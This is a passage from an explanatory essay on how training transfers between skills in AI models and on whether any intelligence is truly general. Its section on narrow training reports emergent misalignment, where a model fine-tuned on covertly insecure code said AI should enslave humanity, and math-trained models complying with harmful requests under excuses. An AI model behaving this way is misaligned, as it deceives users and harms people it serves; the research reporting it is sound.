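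However, 90% of that mixture came from the copy that had already been through reinforcement learning. The experiment shows that fine-tuning can pass the benefits of reinforcement learning to another copy, but not that developers could skip reinforcement learning. Three benchmarks also accounted for about eight of the ten points that reinforcement learning added to the average. One of them was MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options and the original model scored 9.2%, no better than guessing. Much of that gain may again come from presenting answers properly.

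Neither reinforcement learning nor ordinary fine-tuning guarantees transfer or rules it out. Some studies found little or no transfer even from reinforcement learning. In one experiment in *Breaking Barriers* (2025), 100 steps of training on mathematics improved performance in mathematics by 1.7 percentage points, while performance in other domains fell by 0.3 points. The gap widened as training continued. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) concludes that ordinary fine-tuning can generalise as well as reinforcement learning when the data are suitable.

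### Which subjects gain from others

Mathematics is a convenient subject for these experiments because a computer can check the answers, but it may not be typical. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train copies of two models, each copy on 3,000 examples from one of six domains: mathematics, programming, science, logic, tables and simulation (predicting what a piece of code will do). The models improved at mathematics, programming and science after training in other domains, but they improved much less at logic, tables and simulation unless the training included them.

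*When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in another model, Qwen3-4B-Base. The logic problems were about an island where some people always tell the truth and the rest always lie, and the puzzles covered 36 other types. The table shows how many percentage points each copy of the model gained during training.

| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
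|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Logic training improved mathematics almost as much as mathematics training did. Logic puzzles about liars teach no algebra, so the model must mostly have learned to make better use of mathematics it already knew, or to present its answers better. Yang et al. and Cheng et al. both think pretraining explains the pattern, because it probably included a lot of mathematics and far fewer logic puzzles. This is plausible, but neither group could test it by comparing models with different pretraining data.

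Cheng and colleagues also tested whether training had added new abilities or made old ones more reliable. They let models attempt each problem many times and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. On competition mathematics, the smaller original model caught up with its trained copy once both had 64 attempts, so it could already solve those problems occasionally. On zebra puzzles, which ask the solver to work out from clues who lives in which house, the trained copies had practised on such puzzles and could solve some that the originals couldn't solve even with many attempts. Four other models trained mainly on mathematics scored 1.2% or less on zebra puzzles, compared with 39% and 45% for the two trained on all six domains. Gaining a new skill therefore seems to require training on something similar, at least in models of this size.

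### Games, code and pictures

Countdown is a good test of transfer because it involves so little knowledge. The player combines given numbers to reach a target, for example making 96 from 3, 7 and 25 with (25 + 7) × 3. Yet training on it raised Qwen3-14B-Base's score in graduate-level science from 44.1% to 53.0%, as the earlier table shows. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model learned from the game to try an idea, check it and go back if it failed. The same data barely improved the mathematics of InternLM2.5-20B, which is larger but started out weaker at reasoning. Trying and checking ideas probably helps only if the model also knows enough about the subject.

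In 2025 Bo Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base to play Kuhn poker, a three-card version of poker, against copies of itself. Its scores rose by 8.6% in mathematics and 8.4% in general reasoning. These gains are less impressive because Yang and colleagues found that the same model improved in mathematics after every kind of training they tried.

The effect of training on computer code is harder to study because models usually learn code in pretraining, and repeatedly pretraining large models is expensive. In 2024 Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues pretrained small models on different mixtures of text and code. Compared with training on text alone, adding code improved scores for reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2% and for general knowledge by up to 4.2%. These are relative gains, so an 8.2% improvement would raise a score of 50% to about 54%. The same year, Jackson Petty and colleagues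 found that more code helped with arithmetic and with tasks that need structured output, but harmed performance on some tests of grammar and general knowledge. When the total amount of training data is fixed, adding code means training on less of other kinds of data.

Learning from pictures can also help with text. According to *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, reinforcement learning on visual tasks improved the model's scores on two text benchmarks of knowledge and science. But the model generalised less well when human-designed visual examples were added during fine-tuning than when it was fine-tuned on text alone.

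### Forgetting and interference

New training can damage a model's older abilities because it changes the same adjustable values those abilities depend on. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small neural network to add one to other numbers and then to add two. Learning the second set of sums almost wiped out its ability to do the first, a problem they called catastrophic interference.

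Language models rarely forget so completely, but the order of training can matter a lot. Yang and colleagues trained copies of their model on mathematics and science in both orders.

| Training | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|
| One subject only | 82.8% | 38.3% |
| Mathematics, then science | 83.3% | 40.8% |
| Science, then mathematics | 77.8% | 25.4% |

Training a model on mathematics after science lowered its science score by about a third. Earlier training can also make later learning harder. A copy trained on science, then mathematics, then logic scored 63.8% on logic, while a copy trained on logic alone scored 88.1%. Training on a mix of all three subjects avoided most of this interference and produced scores of 80.4% in mathematics, 40.0% in science and 95.4% in logic.

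Training on harder problems can also worsen performance on other tasks. When Cheng and colleagues replaced a broad set of mathematics training problems with a harder selection, scores in competition mathematics rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, but scores on a set of easy programming problems fell from 82.3% to 73.1%.

Reinforcement learning often causes less forgetting, partly because the model practises on its own attempts instead of imitating another model's style. Huan and colleagues asked their two trained copies to write an email to a boss about quitting, then compared each answer with what the original model would probably have written. The copy trained with reinforcement learning differed in the ranking of 14 word fragments. The fine-tuned copy differed in 158, including many uses of "Wait" and "Alternatively", which are useful when working through a proof but unnecessary in this email.

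### When narrow training changes broad behaviour

Training a model on a narrow task can also make it behave badly on unrelated ones. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, for instance saying that AI should enslave humanity. The researchers called this emergent misalignment because nobody had trained the model to behave badly in these ways.

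In a control experiment, the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and training on these examples had almost no such effect. The flawed code was the same, so the model must have learned something from the apparent deception. OpenAI researchers later found activity inside affected models that corresponded to a "toxic persona", and reversed most of the change by training them on a few hundred harmless examples. Changing a shared feature like this affects answers across subjects, so transfer can be very broad.

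Ordinary mathematics training can have a similar but milder effect. After Ren and colleagues fine-tuned models on math problems with full reasoning, the models complied with more harmful requests. Their responses often included an excuse for complying, such as that the request was "for educational purposes". Such excuses appeared in 67% of one model's responses to harmful requests, compared with 31% after training on the same problems without the full reasoning and 6% before training. Ren and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to keep looking for ways around obstacles and treated its own refusal as an obstacle.

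### From one robot body to another

Transfer can also be tested between robots, which may have different joints and cameras. In 2023 researchers from 21 institutions pooled more than a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot for the Open X-Embodiment project. They used part of this data to train one model, RT-1-X, to control several robots. In laboratories with little data of their own, it succeeded about 50% more often, on average, than the methods those laboratories had developed for their own robots.

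A second program, RT-2-X, provided clearer evidence of transfer. The researchers tested a Google robot on skills that were missing from its training data but present in recordings from a smaller robot arm.

| Training data | Success on those skills |
|---|---|
| The Google robot's data only | 27% |
| Data from several robots, without that smaller arm | 43% |
| Data from several robots, including the smaller arm | 76% |

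The drop from 76% to 43% is hard to explain unless skills passed from one robot to the other. But pooling data made the smaller program, RT-1-X, worse at the Google robot's original tasks. It succeeded on 73% of them, while a version trained only for that robot succeeded on 92%. The much larger RT-2-X scored 91%, so a bigger model seems better able to learn from many robots without losing skill on one. Similarly, in Ren and colleagues' experiments, the largest model improved broadly after mathematics training, while the smallest improved little or got worse.

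More recent robots have carried skills into unfamiliar homes. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence trained a model called π0.5 to tidy kitchens and bedrooms with a wheeled, two-armed robot. In the first stage of training, 97.6% of the examples came from other sources, including other robots and the web. Removing the other robots' data made the model noticeably worse at household tasks. Later that year the company found that training on videos of people could roughly double the robot's performance on some tasks shown only in the videos. The videos hardly helped unless the model had first been pretrained on a wide variety of robots and settings.

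These bodies look different, but the robots all have to find an object, move a gripper or hand towards it and grasp it at the right moment. Thorndike and Woodworth would probably have called these shared steps identical elements. The results don't show that learning to fold laundry makes a robot better at planning or mathematics.

### Removing the training data

Another way to study transfer is to remove the training data for one skill and see how much of the skill remains. To limit misuse, Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026 with plans to let anyone download the model. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of a test of exploiting real software flaws.

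| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (the previous model) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without cyberattack material | 81.0% |
| A version of K3.1 Pro trained with that material | 90.5% |

Without the removed material, the model failed on 19% of the tasks instead of 9.5%, so the material helped. But the filtered model still improved on K3 by 83% as much as the unfiltered model did. General programming practice may account for much of that. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out what it will do and write a program, all of which ordinary programming also requires.

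The comparison can't show that the filtered model learned to hack entirely by transfer. The launch announcement from Kimi, Moonshot's AI brand, describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more training, so it kept whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot removed security data from a later stage of training and from reinforcement learning but kept general programming tasks. The model may still have learned relevant skills from some of those tasks, since fixing a bug and finding a security flaw can be nearly the same job.

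Kimi K3 also shows that general ability doesn't automatically bring skill at hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 did much worse than the leading American models when British and American government institutes tested it on cyberattacks. To measure transfer properly, K3's developer, Moonshot, would have to pretrain two models, one without any security material, and give both the same later training. That would be very expensive with a model of nearly 3 trillion adjustable values.

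### Is AI reasoning tied to familiar subjects?

In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation argues that today's reasoning models can automate work in a domain if pretraining has covered it well and the model can get exact feedback on whether its answers are correct. The Foundation infers that AI reasoning depends on domain knowledge and that models still depend on training on particular tasks. In its view, human reasoning isn't limited in this way.

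The evidence on pretraining partly supports the claim. Models improved little at logic puzzles and zebra puzzles without practising them directly, and training on Countdown helped InternLM much less than it helped a better-prepared model. But the reasoning that models practised on one kind of task also helped them with others, even if they still needed knowledge from pretraining. A model that practised combining numbers became better at graduate-level science, and one that practised programming became much better at competition mathematics.

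Exact feedback seems less important than the Foundation suggests, at least during training. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on everyday chat requests, which have no single correct answer. A reward model, a program trained to predict which answers people prefer, graded the responses. This training improved performance in mathematics and programming nearly as much as training on mathematics problems with checked answers did. But training with checked answers brought only limited gains on open-ended tasks, whatever the training questions were.

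These experiments used fairly small models, and their limits may not apply to the best ones. The Foundation made its claim when the best models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, whose games are meant to be unfamiliar. Newer models have since reached the top score, which makes it harder to argue that models can reason only in domains they already know well, though some may have been trained on similar games. It is also becoming harder to test transfer in leading models. Moonshot reports that K3.1 Pro improved in every domain, but its reinforcement learning covered hundreds of domains, so the gains may not be evidence of transfer.

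The Foundation also overstates the contrast between AI models and people. People can reason about unfamiliar things, but they often fail to use what they know in a new setting. Most students needed a hint before they applied the general's plan to the tumour, and children in Kolkata who calculated change correctly in the market struggled with similar arithmetic at school.

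## Is any intelligence truly general?

Most definitions of AGI treat people as the model of general intelligence. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks this is a mistake because human intelligence is specialised. When he said so on a podcast in December 2025, Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect".

### LeCun, Hassabis and chess

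The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his argument that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, and that it is an illusion that human intelligence is general. His example was chess, which people play badly because they can't remember enough possible sequences of moves. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, he adds that if we had general intelligence, a $30 gadget couldn't beat us at chess.

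Hassabis answered that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which covers every environment a computer could simulate. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but called brains "extremely general". He was impressed that people had invented chess, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

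Goldfeder, LeCun and two colleagues take the argument further in a 2026 paper. They conclude that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since it isn't hard to write a program that beats him.

Carlsen's losses to computers show less than Goldfeder and colleagues suggest. The losses show that human ability at chess is limited, not that the range of human abilities is narrow. The program that beats him can't drive a car. Goldfeder and colleagues also mention echolocation, which is more relevant because it is a gap in what people can do, though part of that gap is due to our ears rather than our intelligence.

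### A replacement for AGI

Goldfeder and colleagues think a definition of the field's goal should meet three criteria: the goal must be feasible, the definition must be consistent (intelligence described as general must really be general), and there must be a way to measure progress. They reject Legg and Hutter's definition as infeasible. They argue that Hassabis's definition and Hendrycks and colleagues' comparison with a well-educated adult are inconsistent because humans aren't general, and that the definition in OpenAI's charter fails the measurement criterion because the list of valuable tasks keeps growing.

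They instead propose superhuman adaptable intelligence, the ability to learn to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and to learn useful tasks that humans can't. This goal is at least as broad as the one they reject, because a single system that met it could learn everything Hassabis's AGI can do, and more.

The real difference is in how they would build it. They expect specialists to win, and don't want the AI that folds proteins to be the one that folds laundry. They also doubt that language models are the best route, partly because a model that writes one fragment of text after another can accumulate errors. LeCun has expressed this as a formula:

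chance of a fully correct answer = (1 − e)ⁿ

Here e is the chance of an error in each fragment and n is the number of fragments. If e is 1%, an answer of 100 fragments has a 37% chance of being correct, and one of 1,000 fragments has a 0.004% chance. But the formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects one, and models that reason at length often check their work and go back. Faisal writes in *ARC Prize 2026* that Claude has since helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which takes far more than 1,000 fragments.

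### The no-free-lunch theorem

LeCun's more theoretical argument relies on the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s. One is that if every possible problem is equally likely, all methods of learning from examples have the same average accuracy on cases they haven't seen.

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates this with bowls of oats. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Suppose a learner has tried six kinds, found none of them tasty, and must guess whether each of the other two is tasty. The table shows how many of the two guesses would be right for each of the four possible combinations of answers.

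| Learner's guess | Truth: neither is tasty | Only the first | Only the second | Both | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither is tasty | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Only the second | 50% | 0% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Both | 0% | 50% | 50% | 100% | 50% |

*Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) explains that for every situation in which a learning method does well, there is an inverse situation in which it does badly. A learner that expects patterns to continue therefore does no better overall than one that expects them to break.

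The result assumes that the four combinations are equally likely whatever the first six bowls were like. The six bowls are then useless as evidence, so Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe this as assuming that learning is impossible. Suppose instead that similar oats tend to taste similar, so there is a 70% chance that neither kind is tasty and a 10% chance of each other combination. The first learner would then average 80% accuracy, the second 50% and the third 20%.

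*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) denies that the theorems are a reason to treat all problems as equally likely. Wolpert thinks their main lesson is that a method's success depends on how well it fits the problems it is used on. He also warns that one has to know which problems are more likely, not just that some are. If the 70% chance had belonged to "both", the third learner would have averaged 80%.

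### Why one learner can suit many problems

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) argues that real problems differ from random ones in a way that learners can exploit. A computer can compress data that has a pattern, for example by storing "a thousand zeros" instead of the zeros themselves. Random data hardly ever compresses. At most about one in a million random strings of bits, of any given length, can be shortened by 21 bits or more. Real datasets usually compress well, so a learner that prefers simple patterns has an advantage on many kinds of problem.

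In one experiment, tables of data on subjects such as flight delays and clicks on adverts were turned into pictures and given to networks designed to recognise images. The pictures had no meaningful shapes, but the networks still learned patterns that held for new cases. Language models gave higher probability to simple sequences of numbers than to complex ones even before training, when their adjustable values were random.

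These results show that one kind of learner can do better than chance in very different fields, but they don't show that it can match a specialist in each. Wolpert objects that a similar attempt to refute the theorems merely assumes that simple problems are more likely. Goldblum and colleagues have evidence for that assumption from many datasets, but they still have to assume that future data will be like past data. Every learner, including a person, has to make some assumption of this kind.

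A related theorem covers searching for the best of many options, such as the highest point in a landscape. Igel and Toussaint explain in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that when all the problems in a set are equally likely, the theorem holds only if shuffling the values of the options in any problem always produces another problem in the set. Shuffling the heights in a real landscape would put peaks next to pits at random, and few practical sets of problems include anything so disordered.

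So the theorems rule out a learner that does well at every conceivable problem, but not one that can learn nearly everything people care about.

### Limited time and memory

Limited resources are another reason to specialise. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that if a system divides a fixed amount of energy among more and more tasks, the amount for each approaches zero. This argument would be decisive if every task needed separate training, but tasks often share skills. In the Open X-Embodiment experiments, training on several robots made a small program worse at one robot's original tasks, but a much larger program lost almost no performance.

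Some large models send each input to specialised parts of the network, which Goldfeder and colleagues count as specialisation. But a system with specialised parts can still do a wide range of tasks.

LeCun and Manyika discuss an early attempt at generality, the General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote in the 1950s. It was based on the idea that a computer could solve any problem by searching through possible answers if it had a way to recognise a good one. But there are usually too many possible answers to search. A salesman who wants the shortest round trip through 10 cities has 181,440 routes to choose from. A computer that checked a billion routes a second would need about two years for 20 cities and about ten million years for 25. Better methods use the structure of the problem to avoid checking every route, but the same shortcuts may not help with a different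 problem.

### What a Turing machine can learn

Hassabis also argued that brains and large AI models are approximate Turing machines, and that such a system can in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can do any calculation that any other computer can.

Carrying out a calculation is different from learning how to do it. A patient person with enough paper could follow any computer program by hand. But a 1980s home computer with enough extra memory could also run any program, and nobody would call it generally intelligent.

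Some rules also take too many examples to learn. Suppose a rule gives "yes" or "no" for each of the 2²⁰ (about a million) settings of 20 switches. A few examples may be enough to learn a simple rule, but if the answers are random, a learner has to see all of them. With 100 switches there would be about 10³⁰ settings, more than anyone could ever see.

No program can learn to predict every computable series of 0s and 1s, even with unlimited data. For any learning program, a second program can run a copy of it and always output the opposite of its prediction. The resulting series is computable, but the learner gets every digit wrong. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a 2014 post on LessWrong, similarly notes that no computable intelligence can do well in all environments. Hassabis's claim is therefore too strong if taken literally, though few practical problems are designed to defeat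 the learner.

Goldfeder and colleagues reply to Hassabis that people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems, because their memory, time and attention are finite. They are right, but most of the remaining problems have no pattern to find, like the random switches, so failing to learn them is a poor reason to call someone's intelligence narrow.

### Abilities that conflict

The psychologist Alison Gopnik rejects general intelligence for a different reason. She tells Scientific American that different problems need different abilities, and that some abilities conflict. Young children learn quickly and flexibly, but their rapidly changing minds make them poor long-term planners. She thinks similar limits apply to machines.

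Mental abilities could conflict in this way even though test scores correlate positively, just as decathletes' bodies may involve trade-offs that are hard to see from their overall ability. But knowing that two abilities conflict doesn't tell us how much improving one weakens the other. Adults, for example, plan much better than small children and can still learn new languages and trades.

*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* uses invented numbers to show when trade-offs would favour a specialist. It rates minds from 0 to 100 on three abilities and multiplies the ratings to get each mind's power, so a low rating on any one ability greatly reduces that power.

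| Mind | Social | Spatial | Scientific | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Partial specialist | 20 | 20 | 5 | 2,000 |
| Specialist | 100 | 5 | 5 | 2,500 |

If all three took the same effort to build, the specialist would be the best choice. Whether real minds have trade-offs this steep is an empirical question. A commenter replies that people have become good at chemical engineering and programming, even though evolution never prepared them for either. That would be surprising if building a generalist and letting it specialise were a poor strategy.

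### Can we rank minds on one line?

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject the common assumption that a single line runs from narrow AI through human-level intelligence to superintelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and consider it more general when it works across a wider range of goals and environments. Since there are many possible goals and environments, and no uniquely correct way to weight them, any single intelligence score is arbitrary.

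Suppose one system scores 90 on language and 40 on vision, while another scores 60 and 80. With equal weights, the second is ahead by 70 to 65. Counting language for 70% of the total is no less correct, and it puts the first ahead by 75 to 66.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make, such as confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle. They argue that one bizarre mistake doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, since optical illusions fool people too. A high IQ score also doesn't show that a machine has the other abilities that people with high scores usually have. Kelly and colleagues' results with *Humanity's First Exam*, their benchmark of easy questions, fit this view because models and people had different weak points.

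Their case is weaker where they cite Howard Gardner for the claim that different intellectual skills correlate poorly in people, since most studies find positive correlations. Their main argument still holds because correlations among people don't establish how to compare a person with an octopus or a language model.

### Generality as a matter of degree

Some comparisons hold even without a single scale. In the example above, a third system that scored 30 on language and 20 on vision would come last however the two scores were weighted. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves accept that chess programs are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric".

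LessWrong's *General intelligence* defends the term in a comparative sense. It says that people have "significantly more generally applicable intelligence than chimpanzees" but don't learn everything equally well. We find walking easier than calculus, for example, even though calculus is objectively simpler. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a person can look at both and imagine a huge dam with a honeycomb structure inside.

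Another argument on the page is that tasks as different as sailing a ship and forging a sword must share some underlying mental work, because people are better than other primates at all of them. This is plausible, but some of the human advantage comes from building on what earlier generations learned, so a single ability, such as learning from others, could explain part of that advantage.

People can be more general than chimpanzees and still be far from universal. LeCun is right that human abilities cover a small part of what is conceivable, but they also cover far more than evolution could have prepared us for, as Hassabis argues.

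### Words and facts

Whether human intelligence should be called "general" is a question about language. LeCun makes this fairly clear in his conversation with Manyika, where he says he disagrees with the word but has no doubt that machines will eventually match people in every domain. Hassabis accepts that finite systems specialise. Which tasks should count, and how much, depends on what people want from a machine, so it is not a question of language or of fact.

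Other disagreements are about facts:

- **Specialists and generalists:** whether one system can match specialists in many fields at a reasonable cost. Researchers can test this by giving both the same resources.
- **Distance between skills:** how much learning one skill helps with another.
- **Language models:** whether they can reach human level in every field. LeCun thinks they can't.

Some skills are closer together than others. In an example from LessWrong, an AI that can drive blue cars can almost certainly drive red ones, but an AI that plays noughts and crosses can't necessarily recognise cats. People who disagree about general intelligence often disagree about whether most pairs of skills are more like the first case or the second. This matters for safety because a developer may want an AI to have one skill and not another. Programming and hacking seem fairly close, since Kimi K3.1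 Pro remained good at hacking after Moonshot removed cyberattack material from its later training.

Disagreement about definitions can also make a prediction impossible to check. On the podcast in December 2025, LeCun called people who expected AGI within a year or two "completely delusional". Nine months later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he believed the company had reached it. Whether that proves LeCun wrong depends on the definition of AGI.
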